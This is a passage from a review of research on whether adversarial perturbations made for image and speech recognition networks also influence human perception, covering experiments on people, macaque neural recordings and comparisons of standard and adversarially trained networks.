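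Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks associate some of the same features with the same labels, but they do not think participants spontaneously recognised most of the objects. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but nobody takes it for one. A classifier must always pick a label, so its output cannot show this difference. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and that people and current networks classify objects in fundamentally different ways.

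Neither group tested ordinary small perturbations, so neither conclusion settles whether these affect people. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the target class in a photograph with tiny changes to every pixel. They attribute this to the limits of eyesight and computer screens, not to how people recognise objects, and note that some published perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues object that people also ignore many features they can see clearly. Eyesight is therefore not the only difference between people and networks, but its limits could still explain why the smallest perturbations have no visible effect.

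### Adversarial sounds

An unsuitable test can also fail to detect an ability that people have. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so that a speech recogniser still recognised them but listeners heard only noise, and nobody could transcribe the messages when asked. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, made new clips by the same method but asked listeners to choose between two answers instead of transcribing what they heard. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments.

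| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which clip contains speech, the original or the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip has finished | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Chance accuracy was 50% throughout. Playing a clip backwards preserves its length, loudness and frequencies, much as flipping a perturbation preserves its statistics. Seeing a word such as "medicine" in the options might help a listener make out "laughter is the best", but accuracy was 69.8% even when participants heard the clip only once, before they saw the options.

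The sums are the strongest evidence that people understood the content, since mishearing one word usually changes the answer. The phrase experiments were easier in one respect, because they used the 20 clips that earlier participants had most often classified correctly as speech or non-speech.

The clips began as real speech, and the distortion removed sounds that the recogniser did not need, so listeners who understood the message were right rather than fooled. The recogniser was an older system that did not use a neural network. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people and neural networks share non-robust features, but they show that people can fail to report a pattern and still use it when they have to choose.

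### When people notice

Whether people notice a perturbation depends strongly on its size. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one unchanged and four perturbed with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They detected those of 4/255 more than half the time, and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time.

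These participants knew what to look for, had seen examples and could compare several versions of the same bird, so people not expecting an attack would probably notice less. Still, the result suggests that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is close to the point where careful observers begin to see the change. Elsayed and colleagues used 32/255 and intended the perturbation to be noticeable.

Other attacks don't limit how much the pixels can change. They recolour a photograph or partly redraw it with an image generator, and their designers often say that people cannot see the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six such attacks with 346 people, who rated images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Unmodified photographs averaged 0.87 and altered ones −1.26.

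To count as imperceptible, an attack had to pass an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the difference is smaller than a limit set in advance, here 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test may find no difference only because the study was too small. None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The least noticeable attack had a gap of about 1.1 points and fooled the targeted network, which had adversarial training, on only 8% of images. The attack that fooled this network most often, on 92% of images, had the lowest realism ratings.

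Automated measures of image quality were a poor substitute for human ratings. Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, the best had a rank correlation of 0.46 with people's ratings for one attack and less than 0.3 for each of the others.

Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether images that fooled more networks looked more or less real to people. They tested each altered image on four further networks without adversarial training. Within each attack, the rank correlation between the realism rating and the number of networks fooled was between −0.16 and 0.08, so the two were largely unrelated. This may be partly because the number of networks fooled varied little. For five of the six attacks, between 42% and 92% of the images fooled none of the four. The ratings also measure only whether an image looks altered. A perturbation that transfers well between networks could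 make a dog look slightly more like a cat to people without making the photograph look less real.

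## How images made to fool standard networks affect people

Most of the evidence that ordinary adversarial perturbations influence people comes from two studies, the second of which included all seven researchers from the first. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs with these perturbations for less than a tenth of a second. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and gave people unlimited time to look. Both studies found that the perturbations biased people towards the networks' answer, but affected people far less than networks.

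### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from three pairs of familiar categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They perturbed each photograph towards the other category in its pair, changing each pixel value by at most 32 levels on the 0–255 scale (an ℓ∞ limit). To target ten convolutional networks at once, they raised the average log probability that the networks assigned to the target category. They kept only the images that fooled all ten.

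The researchers placed a simulated retina in front of each network as a layer that blurred the image. They calculated the blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack computed its gradient through this layer, which made it less likely to use its limited changes to the image on detail that a person looking at the centre could not see.

Thirty-eight people took part, and each completed between 140 and 950 trials. A trial ran as follows:

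1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for 0.5 to 1 second, and the participant looked at it.
2. The photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds.
3. Ten random high-contrast patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each. These masks cut short the processing of the photograph.
4. The participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

The short exposure had two purposes. It caused people to make some mistakes even with unmodified photographs, which made a small change in accuracy easier to measure. It also left little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones, so the brain worked more like the networks in the study, which pass information in one direction only.

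The researchers also removed photographs that people could have classified by overall colour or brightness. For example, they excluded pictures of pets on large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs.

The perturbation budget was 40 levels in the condition where neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" or "cat". People chose the targeted option significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. People answered faster where the bias was stronger, which suggests the perturbation made them more confident.

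In the other conditions, where the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on the perturbed photographs than on unmodified ones or ones with the same perturbation turned upside down. The difference between the upright and flipped perturbations was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Many participants did not show this difference. With pets, for example, only 22 of 35 were less accurate when the perturbation was upright.

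Elsayed and colleagues gave the size of these effects only in graphs, but Veerabadran and colleagues later reported it for the same data. People's average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones (95% confidence interval). By comparison, the attack fooled unseen networks on most images.

With more time, people could usually see what the photograph showed. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback within the visual system, which the masks interrupt, may help people resist the perturbations. They noticed that many perturbations broke up or strengthened the edges of objects, changed textures, or altered dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. They did not test how the perturbations work.

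### Digits without a time limit

In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues objected that this evidence came from one task with exposures of about 70 milliseconds. They ran two experiments, each with 300 participants, who could study perturbed handwritten digits for as long as they wanted.

The first attack was targeted and changed a limited set of pixels. People named 94.2% of the perturbed digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the unmodified ones. The second attack was untargeted and changed pixels across the whole image in a single step along the sign of the gradient. People's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.7%.

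The larger drop is weak evidence that people and networks share a vulnerability. The second attack changed the images more than five times as much in total, and its largest perturbations were equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size were enough for Tramèr and colleagues to turn one digit into another. Harding and colleagues also did not test flipped or random perturbations for comparison, so ordinary noise could have caused the errors.

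Another task in the same experiments suggests that people rarely made the same error as the network. Participants compared a perturbed digit with an ordinary example of the digit the network had mistaken it for. They correctly called the two different 99.7% of the time in the first experiment and 94.8% of the time in the second.

### Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments

Veerabadran and colleagues treated the brief-viewing test as their Experiment 1. They objected that the perturbation may hide important details and that an answer of "cat" may only mean "less like a dog". They also noted that the perturbation budget of 32 levels is larger than usual in machine learning.

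In a follow-up, fifty people classified the cat and dog images with no time limit. Their error rate was 13.5% with the unflipped perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. The effect therefore did not require time pressure, which strengthens the concern that hidden details could explain at least part of it.

The next three experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side until the participant chose one. Both copies contained the same visible object, so participants could not choose between them just by recognising it. The researchers limited the change to each pixel to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels and attacked six networks at once. Participants viewed the images online, on their own screens, so the attack also had to succeed when the image was rotated, resized or shifted.

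| Experiment | Example of the question | The two copies | Participants | Choices matching the target, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Which picture of a cat is more cat-like? | One perturbed towards "cat", one away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Which picture of something else is more cat-like? | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
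| 4 | Which picture of an omelette is more cat-like? (In other blocks: more truck-like?) | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The intervals combine results from all four limits on perturbation size. The bias grew as the limit increased, and in every experiment it was above chance for each of the four target categories or pairs of categories.

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since both pictures show a cat. But the perturbation towards "cat" might sharpen the picture while the other perturbation blurs it. People could then prefer the clearer cat without responding to anything the networks had learned about cats in particular.

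Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same size and statistics. This is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. In a separate test, people still found the unmirrored version more distorted, but further analysis indicated that they had not based their choices on distortion.

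Experiment 4 deals with both problems by changing the question while keeping the images the same. A general preference for sharper or more distorted copies then cancels out, so the bias must depend on the question people are answering. The weakness is that the question makes little sense, and participants may interpret it in different ways. But this confusion should push answers towards 50%, so it is more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

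The researchers also checked simpler explanations. A few unusual images did not appear to account for the result of Experiment 4, and more visible perturbations did not appear to have a stronger influence. People made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even with perturbations of 16 levels, so the perturbations had not turned the pictures into members of the target category.

These checks also bear on Dujmović and colleagues' objection to earlier work, that people make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. At 16 levels, a participant in Experiment 4 might notice a fur-like patch on an omelette and reason that it looks more like a cat. This is much less plausible at 2 levels. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. However, the instructions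 left some room for second-guessing, because they told participants that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's.

### How small the effect is

At 2 levels, participants in Experiment 4 chose the copy that matched the target 52% of the time. A network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time.

Suppose an observer guesses at random except when the perturbation determines the answer. A score of 52% then means the perturbation determines 4% of the answers, since guessing would have got half of those right anyway. The network's score of 85.3% corresponds to about 71% of the answers.

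An effect this small is detectable only because the experiment was large. Each participant answered 96 questions, not counting attention checks, or about 24 at each budget if the questions were evenly divided. On 24 questions, a score of 52% is only half an answer more than guessing would give, which is too little to reveal the bias in a single person. Together, the 389 participants gave more than 9,000 answers at each budget. If they had all been guessing, the overall score would have varied by only about half a percentage point, so a difference of 2 points would have been very unlikely. The bias at 2 levels was also statistically significant in Experiments 2 and 3.

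The effects on people and networks were also only weakly related for individual images. The researchers compared how strongly each pair of images influenced people with how strongly it influenced a network they had not attacked. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, so a perturbation's effect on a network only roughly predicts its effect on people.

Inattention may account for a little of the gap between people and networks, since a participant who is not looking will score 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute more of it to four differences. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have extensive feedback connections in the brain. For each difference, they cite work in which networks became more robust when made more like people in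 that respect. Their own experiments don't measure how much each difference contributes.

The researchers also warn that a bias too weak to matter for one person could matter across a large population. They give the example of making a politician look more trustworthy, but they tested only judgements about objects and animals. Participants also had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, which people seldom do in daily life.

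### Convolutional and self-attention networks

The size of the effect might also depend on the kind of network that produces the perturbations. Convolutional networks, whose design is partly based on what biologists know about the visual system, build up their representation of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Self-attention networks such as vision transformers, whose design came from language processing, divide the image into patches and use information from all the patches to represent each one.

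Veerabadran and colleagues built a pair of convolutional networks and a pair of self-attention networks, all trained on the same data. The two pairs were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%. They then compared the two kinds of network in two ways.

They first repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind of network. People chose the copy that matched the target 51.5% of the time when the perturbations came from convolutional networks and 52.5% when they came from self-attention networks. Both scores were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

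The 396 people in Experiment 5 saw the two kinds of perturbation side by side. Both copies had a budget of 16 levels and the same target, and participants chose the one that looked more like the target. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points (95% interval). Relative to the variation between participants, this effect was about five times as large as the bias at 2 levels in the earlier experiments.

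One proposed reason is that self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do. The researchers measured shape bias, the share of a network's decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. It was 46.9% for the self-attention networks and 41.7% for the convolutional ones. This difference fits the explanation but is small, and both kinds of network followed texture more often than shape. Comparing only two kinds also can't show that shape bias, rather than some other difference between them, is the reason. As noted earlier, a 2025 study disputes whether such tests measure a preference for texture.

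Another clue is that perturbations from the self-attention networks often ran along the edges of objects in the photograph. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation while preserving its strong edges, ran a standard edge detector on the result and counted the edge elements. The self-attention perturbations contained significantly more edge elements. People tended to prefer whichever copy had the stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16.

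Experiment 5 lacks the safeguard that made Experiment 4 convincing, because the researchers could not reverse the question when both copies had the same target. A participant who preferred the perturbation with more visible structure would have chosen the self-attention version whatever the target was. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but they did find a difference in structure when they measured edges. In the repeat of Experiment 4, which controls for this preference, the advantage of self-attention shrank to one percentage point, and even that estimate is uncertain.

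### What people and networks might share

Perturbations from both kinds of network biased people, so Veerabadran and colleagues argue that convolutional networks' resemblance to the visual cortex cannot be the main reason for the bias. The simulated retina was not essential either. In the later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong increase in the bias from adding it, although Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it was important.

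They conclude instead that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images. These describe patterns that involve many pixels together, such as an edge that continues along a curve. Simple statistics describe only single pixels or pairs of pixels, such as average brightness or how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be. If some higher-order patterns are more common in pictures of cats, both a network and a person could learn to treat them as faint evidence of a cat.

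This explanation fits the results, but it rests mainly on ruling out other explanations. None of these experiments identified a particular statistic, measured how well it predicts the category in ordinary photographs, and then showed that changing it alone shifts people's answers. The edge analysis comes closest, but the edges were a by-product of the attack, and the researchers did not vary them separately.

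### Perturbations made for networks, not for people

The effect on people may be weak partly because of which networks were attacked. Some of the change allowed to each image may exploit quirks of those networks that human vision does not share.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found such quirks even in networks that predict brain activity well. They used recordings from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs in a brain scanner. For each network, they fitted a model that uses the values in one layer to predict activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or places. The models were about equally accurate.

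McNeal and Ratan Murty then looked for tiny perturbations that would change a model's prediction. Perturbations made with one standard network often failed to affect models based on others, while those made with adversarially trained networks transferred better. Two networks can therefore predict the same brain responses but be sensitive to different small changes, so at most one of them can match the brain's sensitivity. The study tested only the models' predictions, not how the perturbed images affect a brain or a person's answers.

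Attacking six or ten networks at once, as the two Google studies did, should remove some of these quirks. This may be one reason why Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found almost no effect from perturbations made using a single standard network. Their test was also less sensitive to a faint bias, because participants chose among nine categories that always included the correct one.

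### Replications

No attempt at a direct replication of Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024) concerns picture credits and missing references. The participants' responses are public, so other researchers can check the statistics, but testing whether the 2-point effect is reliable would require new participants and new images.

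*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a much stronger effect. It finds that people often misclassify CIFAR-10 images perturbed by common attacks, and contrasts this with Elsayed and colleagues' finding that people usually recover when they have enough time. But the images used were ones that fool state-of-the-art networks, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so they have less detail to help people recognize the object despite the perturbation. The finding is also about whether people still give the original label, which can change because of noise or lost detail. It does not test the slight lean towards a chosen target that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

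## How images made with adversarially trained networks affect people

Perturbations made with standard networks usually shift people's answers by only a few percentage points. Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks can be larger and can change what most people report seeing.

Gaziv and colleagues had a reason to expect that images made with adversarially trained networks would mislead people. These networks resist very small perturbations, as people do, but still fail under somewhat larger ones. If such a network is a good model of human vision, people should fail under those larger perturbations too, and researchers can use the network to find them.

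### The experiment with nine categories

The photographs came from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine categories are dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Gaziv and colleagues perturbed them using four versions of a ResNet-50, one with standard training and three with adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each network, they used PGD to push photographs either away from their own category or towards one of the other eight.

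They then tested 119 people online. Each trial ran as follows:

1. The participant pressed a button at the centre of the screen, which drew their gaze there.
2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200.
3. Nine category buttons appeared in random positions, and the participant chose one without a time limit.

At an ℓ2 budget of 30, the network trained with a budget of 3 produced the strongest effects. When its perturbations pushed photographs away from their category, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched that category. When they pushed photographs towards a chosen category, people named that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect.

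The researchers also tried a simpler edit, blending each photograph with a real picture from the target category within the same limit on the size of the change, but this hardly changed people's answers either. The network's edits shifted answers towards the target category far more effectively, even though the network used no data from people.

Brief viewing does not explain the result. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, the researchers used no masks, and varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

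The starting picture did not matter much. People named the target 55% of the time when the researchers started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they started from random noise, although the noise often did not produce convincing examples of some categories. The method also worked, though less strongly, for nine new animal categories, which the researchers defined with 60 pictures each.

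Images made with a network adversarially trained with a budget of 3 influenced people much more than images made with one trained with a budget of 1. Raising the budget from 3 to 10 made the images slightly less efficient at influencing people. Images from networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget had significantly weaker targeted effects than images from networks trained with an ℓ2 budget.

The researchers could not run PGD on people, so they compared people with a second network that had the same architecture and training as the one that produced the perturbations, but a different random seed. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in the second network. The similarity between the two networks may explain some of that gap. Smaller perturbations might mislead people if anyone could compute them specifically for human vision.

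### How much a budget of 30 can change

If a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 30 changes all 150,528 values in an image equally, each one moves by 30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. The table compares this with other lengths.

| ℓ2 length | Change per value if spread evenly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 1 level | Turning one black pixel white |
| 3 | 2 levels | Training budget of the most effective network |
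| 30 | 20 levels | Main test on people |
| 130 | 85 levels | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |
| 388 | 255 levels | Turning an all-black image white |

The test budget is ten times the training budget. It is also larger than any perturbation Veerabadran and colleagues used, since their limit of 16 levels per value caps the ℓ2 length at about 24. The two studies therefore differ in perturbation size as well as in the kind of network.

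If a perturbation of the same length changes only a tenth of the values, it can change each by about 62 levels, which is enough to redraw an ear or a snout.

### Whether the picture still shows the same object

Gaziv and colleagues call a budget of 30 small because people can still recognise photographs with random noise of that length, and it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Neither fact shows that a picture changed by PGD still contains the original object. Random noise spreads thinly over the whole image, while PGD puts the change where it has the most effect.

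Elsayed and colleagues proposed using the judgement of people with unlimited time as the standard. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited time, but their participants did not recover the original category when they had 800 milliseconds instead of 100. If people would still answer "cat" after studying the picture, it is reasonable to say that it now shows a cat. In that case the participants were right, and the perturbation was an efficient edit rather than an illusion. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits.

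This effect can also arise at the usual budgets, at least for very small pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examines the CIFAR-10 network that scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, the record in the earlier table. The attack succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. People classified the attacked versions of those images, then the clean versions, and every participant did at least 21% worse on the attacked ones. The researchers classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, based on answers from people and from GPT-4, an older vision-language model.

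The researchers estimate that people would correctly classify 90.46% of the 10,000 attacked images. This estimate assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the network got right, and it implies an accuracy of about 64% on the other 2,629. People sometimes misread tiny pictures, so the overall figure is probably a little high. But participants saw the clean version of each picture second, which may have made the drop in accuracy look larger. The researchers' formula for how robustness grows with computation and data levels off near the same figure, so they suggest that about 90% is near the limit for this test.

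### Perturbations that help people

The same method can make an object easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, perturbed photographs to raise an adversarially trained network's score for the correct category. They showed each picture for 17 milliseconds and asked 62 people which of 16 kinds of animal it contained. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on those perturbed with an ℓ2 budget of 20. Three ordinary methods of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more.

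The researchers then taught people unfamiliar categories, such as four species of moth or four kinds of skin lesion. Participants guessed the category of each picture and then learned the correct answer. In the first block of training, the pictures had perturbations with a budget of 8. The researchers halved the budget after each block and removed the perturbations for the last two blocks. They also started with pictures that the network scored as easy. The final test used unmodified, randomly chosen pictures.

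| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Perturbed pictures | 58% | 45% |
| Easier pictures first | 49% | 44% |
| Both | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The combined method improved accuracy, measured from that level, by 58% for moths and 72% for skin lesions. In a third task, with two kinds of colon tissue, the gain was 33%. Training also took 20% to 23% less time.

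The test pictures contained no perturbations, so participants who had trained on perturbed pictures must have learned something that also holds for ordinary ones. In one moth species, for example, the perturbation enlarged a distinctive spot on each wing. This learning is stronger evidence that people and networks share features than a change in people's answers to a perturbed picture, because it shows that the features the network strengthened were also useful to people viewing unperturbed pictures.

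The method can also pass on a network's mistakes. Strong perturbations made harmless moles look like uniform, smooth blobs, which hid how much real moles vary. Most of the skin pictures showed pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that learners could pick up that bias from the network.

### Images that divide people

Gaziv and colleagues left open which perturbations work on everyone and which work only on some people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used handwritten digits to look for differences between individuals. They used a diffusion model to generate new digits that lay between two categories for a network, or that two networks classified differently, rather than perturbing existing digits within a budget. The diffusion model kept the digits looking like handwriting, so the networks did not need adversarial training for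 that purpose.

Researchers collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For close to 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one or both of the two digits the researchers had aimed for. Training networks further on these answers made them better at predicting people's choices. Also training on one person's own answers improved the predictions for that person by about another 5%, with improvements for 241 of the 246 participants.

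The researchers then tried to make particular pairs of people classify the same image differently. They adapted a network to each of 18 participants and generated digits that the two networks in a pair classified differently. The share of images on which the two people chose different target digits rose by only about 3 percentage points over the first set. When they did differ, the share of cases in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12%. A network can therefore learn some individual quirks, but in this test the researchers gained only modest control over people's choices by using them.

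### Recordings from monkeys

Recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects, show how neurons respond to a perturbation, whereas behaviour shows only the final answer.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, measured how far a perturbation could change the activity at each of 21 recording sites in this region. Their measure was

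average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ < ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r is the firing rate and σ is how much it normally varies between photographs. Dividing by σ makes neurons comparable with the units of an artificial network.

The researchers could not calculate the maximum directly, so they approached it over six days. They used an adversarially trained network to predict the neurons' responses, altered photographs to attack the network, showed the altered images to a monkey and retrained the network on the recorded responses. The next day they repeated the process with new photographs. At a perturbation budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

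The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured, since a better model of the neurons would allow a stronger attack, so single neurons are no more robust on this measure than the best artificial units.

That does not mean a monkey's perception is equally fragile. The researchers took pictures from the category that excited a site least and perturbed them to excite it more. With an average perturbation budget of about 4, the site responded as strongly as it did to the category that normally excited it most. At a budget of 10, it fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for that category. Yet the perturbed pictures usually did not look like that category. The brain presumably combines many neurons to recognise an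 object, so changing one site's response need not change which object the monkey recognises.

Later work controlled several sites at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from groups of about ten sites in three macaques and altered images to push the sites' activity in a direction chosen in advance. The activity typically moved 2.7 times its normal standard deviation in that direction and much less in others. These effects were smaller and less precise than the network had predicted. The researchers could barely see the changes to the images, and they did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different.

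These studies used only adversarially trained networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted neurons' responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from versions meant to suppress a neuron to versions meant to excite it. With the adversarially trained network, the average correlation between the intended and actual responses was 0.855 in one monkey and 0.711 in another, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 with the standard network.

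Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern in a larger comparison, using ten networks and five macaques. Adversarially trained networks controlled neurons most consistently. Their changes to the images looked more like shapes and less like textures than those from the other networks.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor guide

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two models can predict equally well but differ greatly in control. Photographs vary a lot in their coarse patterns but very little in their fine ones, so a model can give a fine pattern far too much weight without making noticeably worse predictions.

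Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A fine pattern has a standard deviation of 0.01. A model of the neuron correctly gives the coarse pattern a weight of 1 but mistakenly gives the fine one a weight of 5. On photographs, the mistake changes the prediction by only about 0.05, so the model looks almost perfect.

An attack on the model changes the image in the direction of the model's weights, so nearly all of the change is in the fine pattern. A perturbation of length 1 raises the model's prediction by √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 but raises the neuron's response by only 1/5.1 ≈ 0.2. An attack of the same length on a model with the correct weights would raise the neuron's response by 1.

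This also explains why some models that cannot control neurons can still predict which images from other models will control them, as Wang and colleagues report. In the example, the faulty model correctly predicts the effect of changing only the coarse pattern. The theory covers linear models of neurons, but the same problem could explain why perturbations from standard networks have so little effect on people.

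### Sounds that separate two models

Researchers can test two models more rigorously than with ordinary photographs by finding inputs on which the models disagree, called controversial stimuli, and checking which model is right. Prince and colleagues made images that one of their two networks predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses.

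Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, did the same for human hearing. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of a network that recognises spoken words against background noise. The two versions made almost identical predictions of brain-scan responses to natural sounds, so their similar accuracy was uninformative.

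The researchers therefore synthesised sounds for which the two sets of predictions were as unrelated as possible across the whole auditory cortex. Some resembled speech and others were warbling tones or bursts of noise. In six new listeners, the adversarially trained version predicted responses to these sounds slightly better than it predicted responses to natural ones, while the standard version's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

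The benefit of adversarial training therefore extends beyond images. But the test measured brain activity, not what people thought they heard. It also probably put the standard network at a disadvantage, because the easiest way to make the two networks disagree is to change the predictions of the more fragile one.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

When researchers compare a robust network with a standard one, people's judgements and neurons' responses tend to match the robust network more closely. Reznik and colleagues compared two robust networks instead. Researchers had previously made images for such comparisons by changing pixels directly, but people often could not recognise anything in them, so Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to keep the images looking like objects.

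They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two based on transformers, and eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship. They made each image as follows:

1. Choose two networks and give each a different target, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. Give BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, a list of random numbers and a mixture of the two categories.
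3. Show the picture to both networks and score it by log p₁(lion) + log p₂(race car), which is highest when each network is confident of its own target.
4. Use an evolutionary search to vary the inputs to BigGAN, favour those with better scores, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, which gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two target categories, with no time limit, and said how confident they were. Ten people judged each image.

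| Predictor | Agreement with a participant's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority choice of other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same four networks, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another individual participant, on all images | 81.3% on average |

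In the first row, the two networks used to make an image always give opposite answers, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The average across the four networks therefore has to be 50%, however closely they resemble people in general. A single network could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored about 86% to 88%, which would leave an average of about 38% for the other three. The near-chance scores show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

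Even when all ten participants agreed about an image, each network matched them only about half the time.

The 17 other networks are better evidence of a general gap, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images and their scores are not fixed by arithmetic. All 17 scored above chance, between 60.7% and 73.2%, but on average they agreed with a participant 14 percentage points less often than another participant did. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share a single alternative way of responding to the images.

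Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to divide robust networks, not people, which probably lowers the scores of similar networks. This gap therefore does not measure how often people and networks disagree about ordinary photographs. The researchers acknowledge that individual people may have comparable blind spots that are hard to find, and the digits made by Wei and colleagues suggest that small ones exist.

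Among the 17 networks, those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people significantly more. But all 17 came from the top 24 places on a leaderboard, so this comparison shows little about how standard and robust networks differ.

### How both sets of findings can be true

A network can be useful for changing people's answers even if its boundary between two categories differs from theirs. Suppose a person uses only one feature, u, and answers "cat" rather than "dog" when u is above zero. A network also uses an irrelevant feature, v, and answers "cat" when u + v is above zero.

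Suppose an image of a dog has the features u = −2 and v = 0, and an attack on the network raises both equally. The network's answer changes once both have risen by 1, a perturbation of length 1.41, and the person's changes once both have risen by 2, a length of 2.83. The attack can change both answers, but changing the person's answer takes twice the perturbation, as in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

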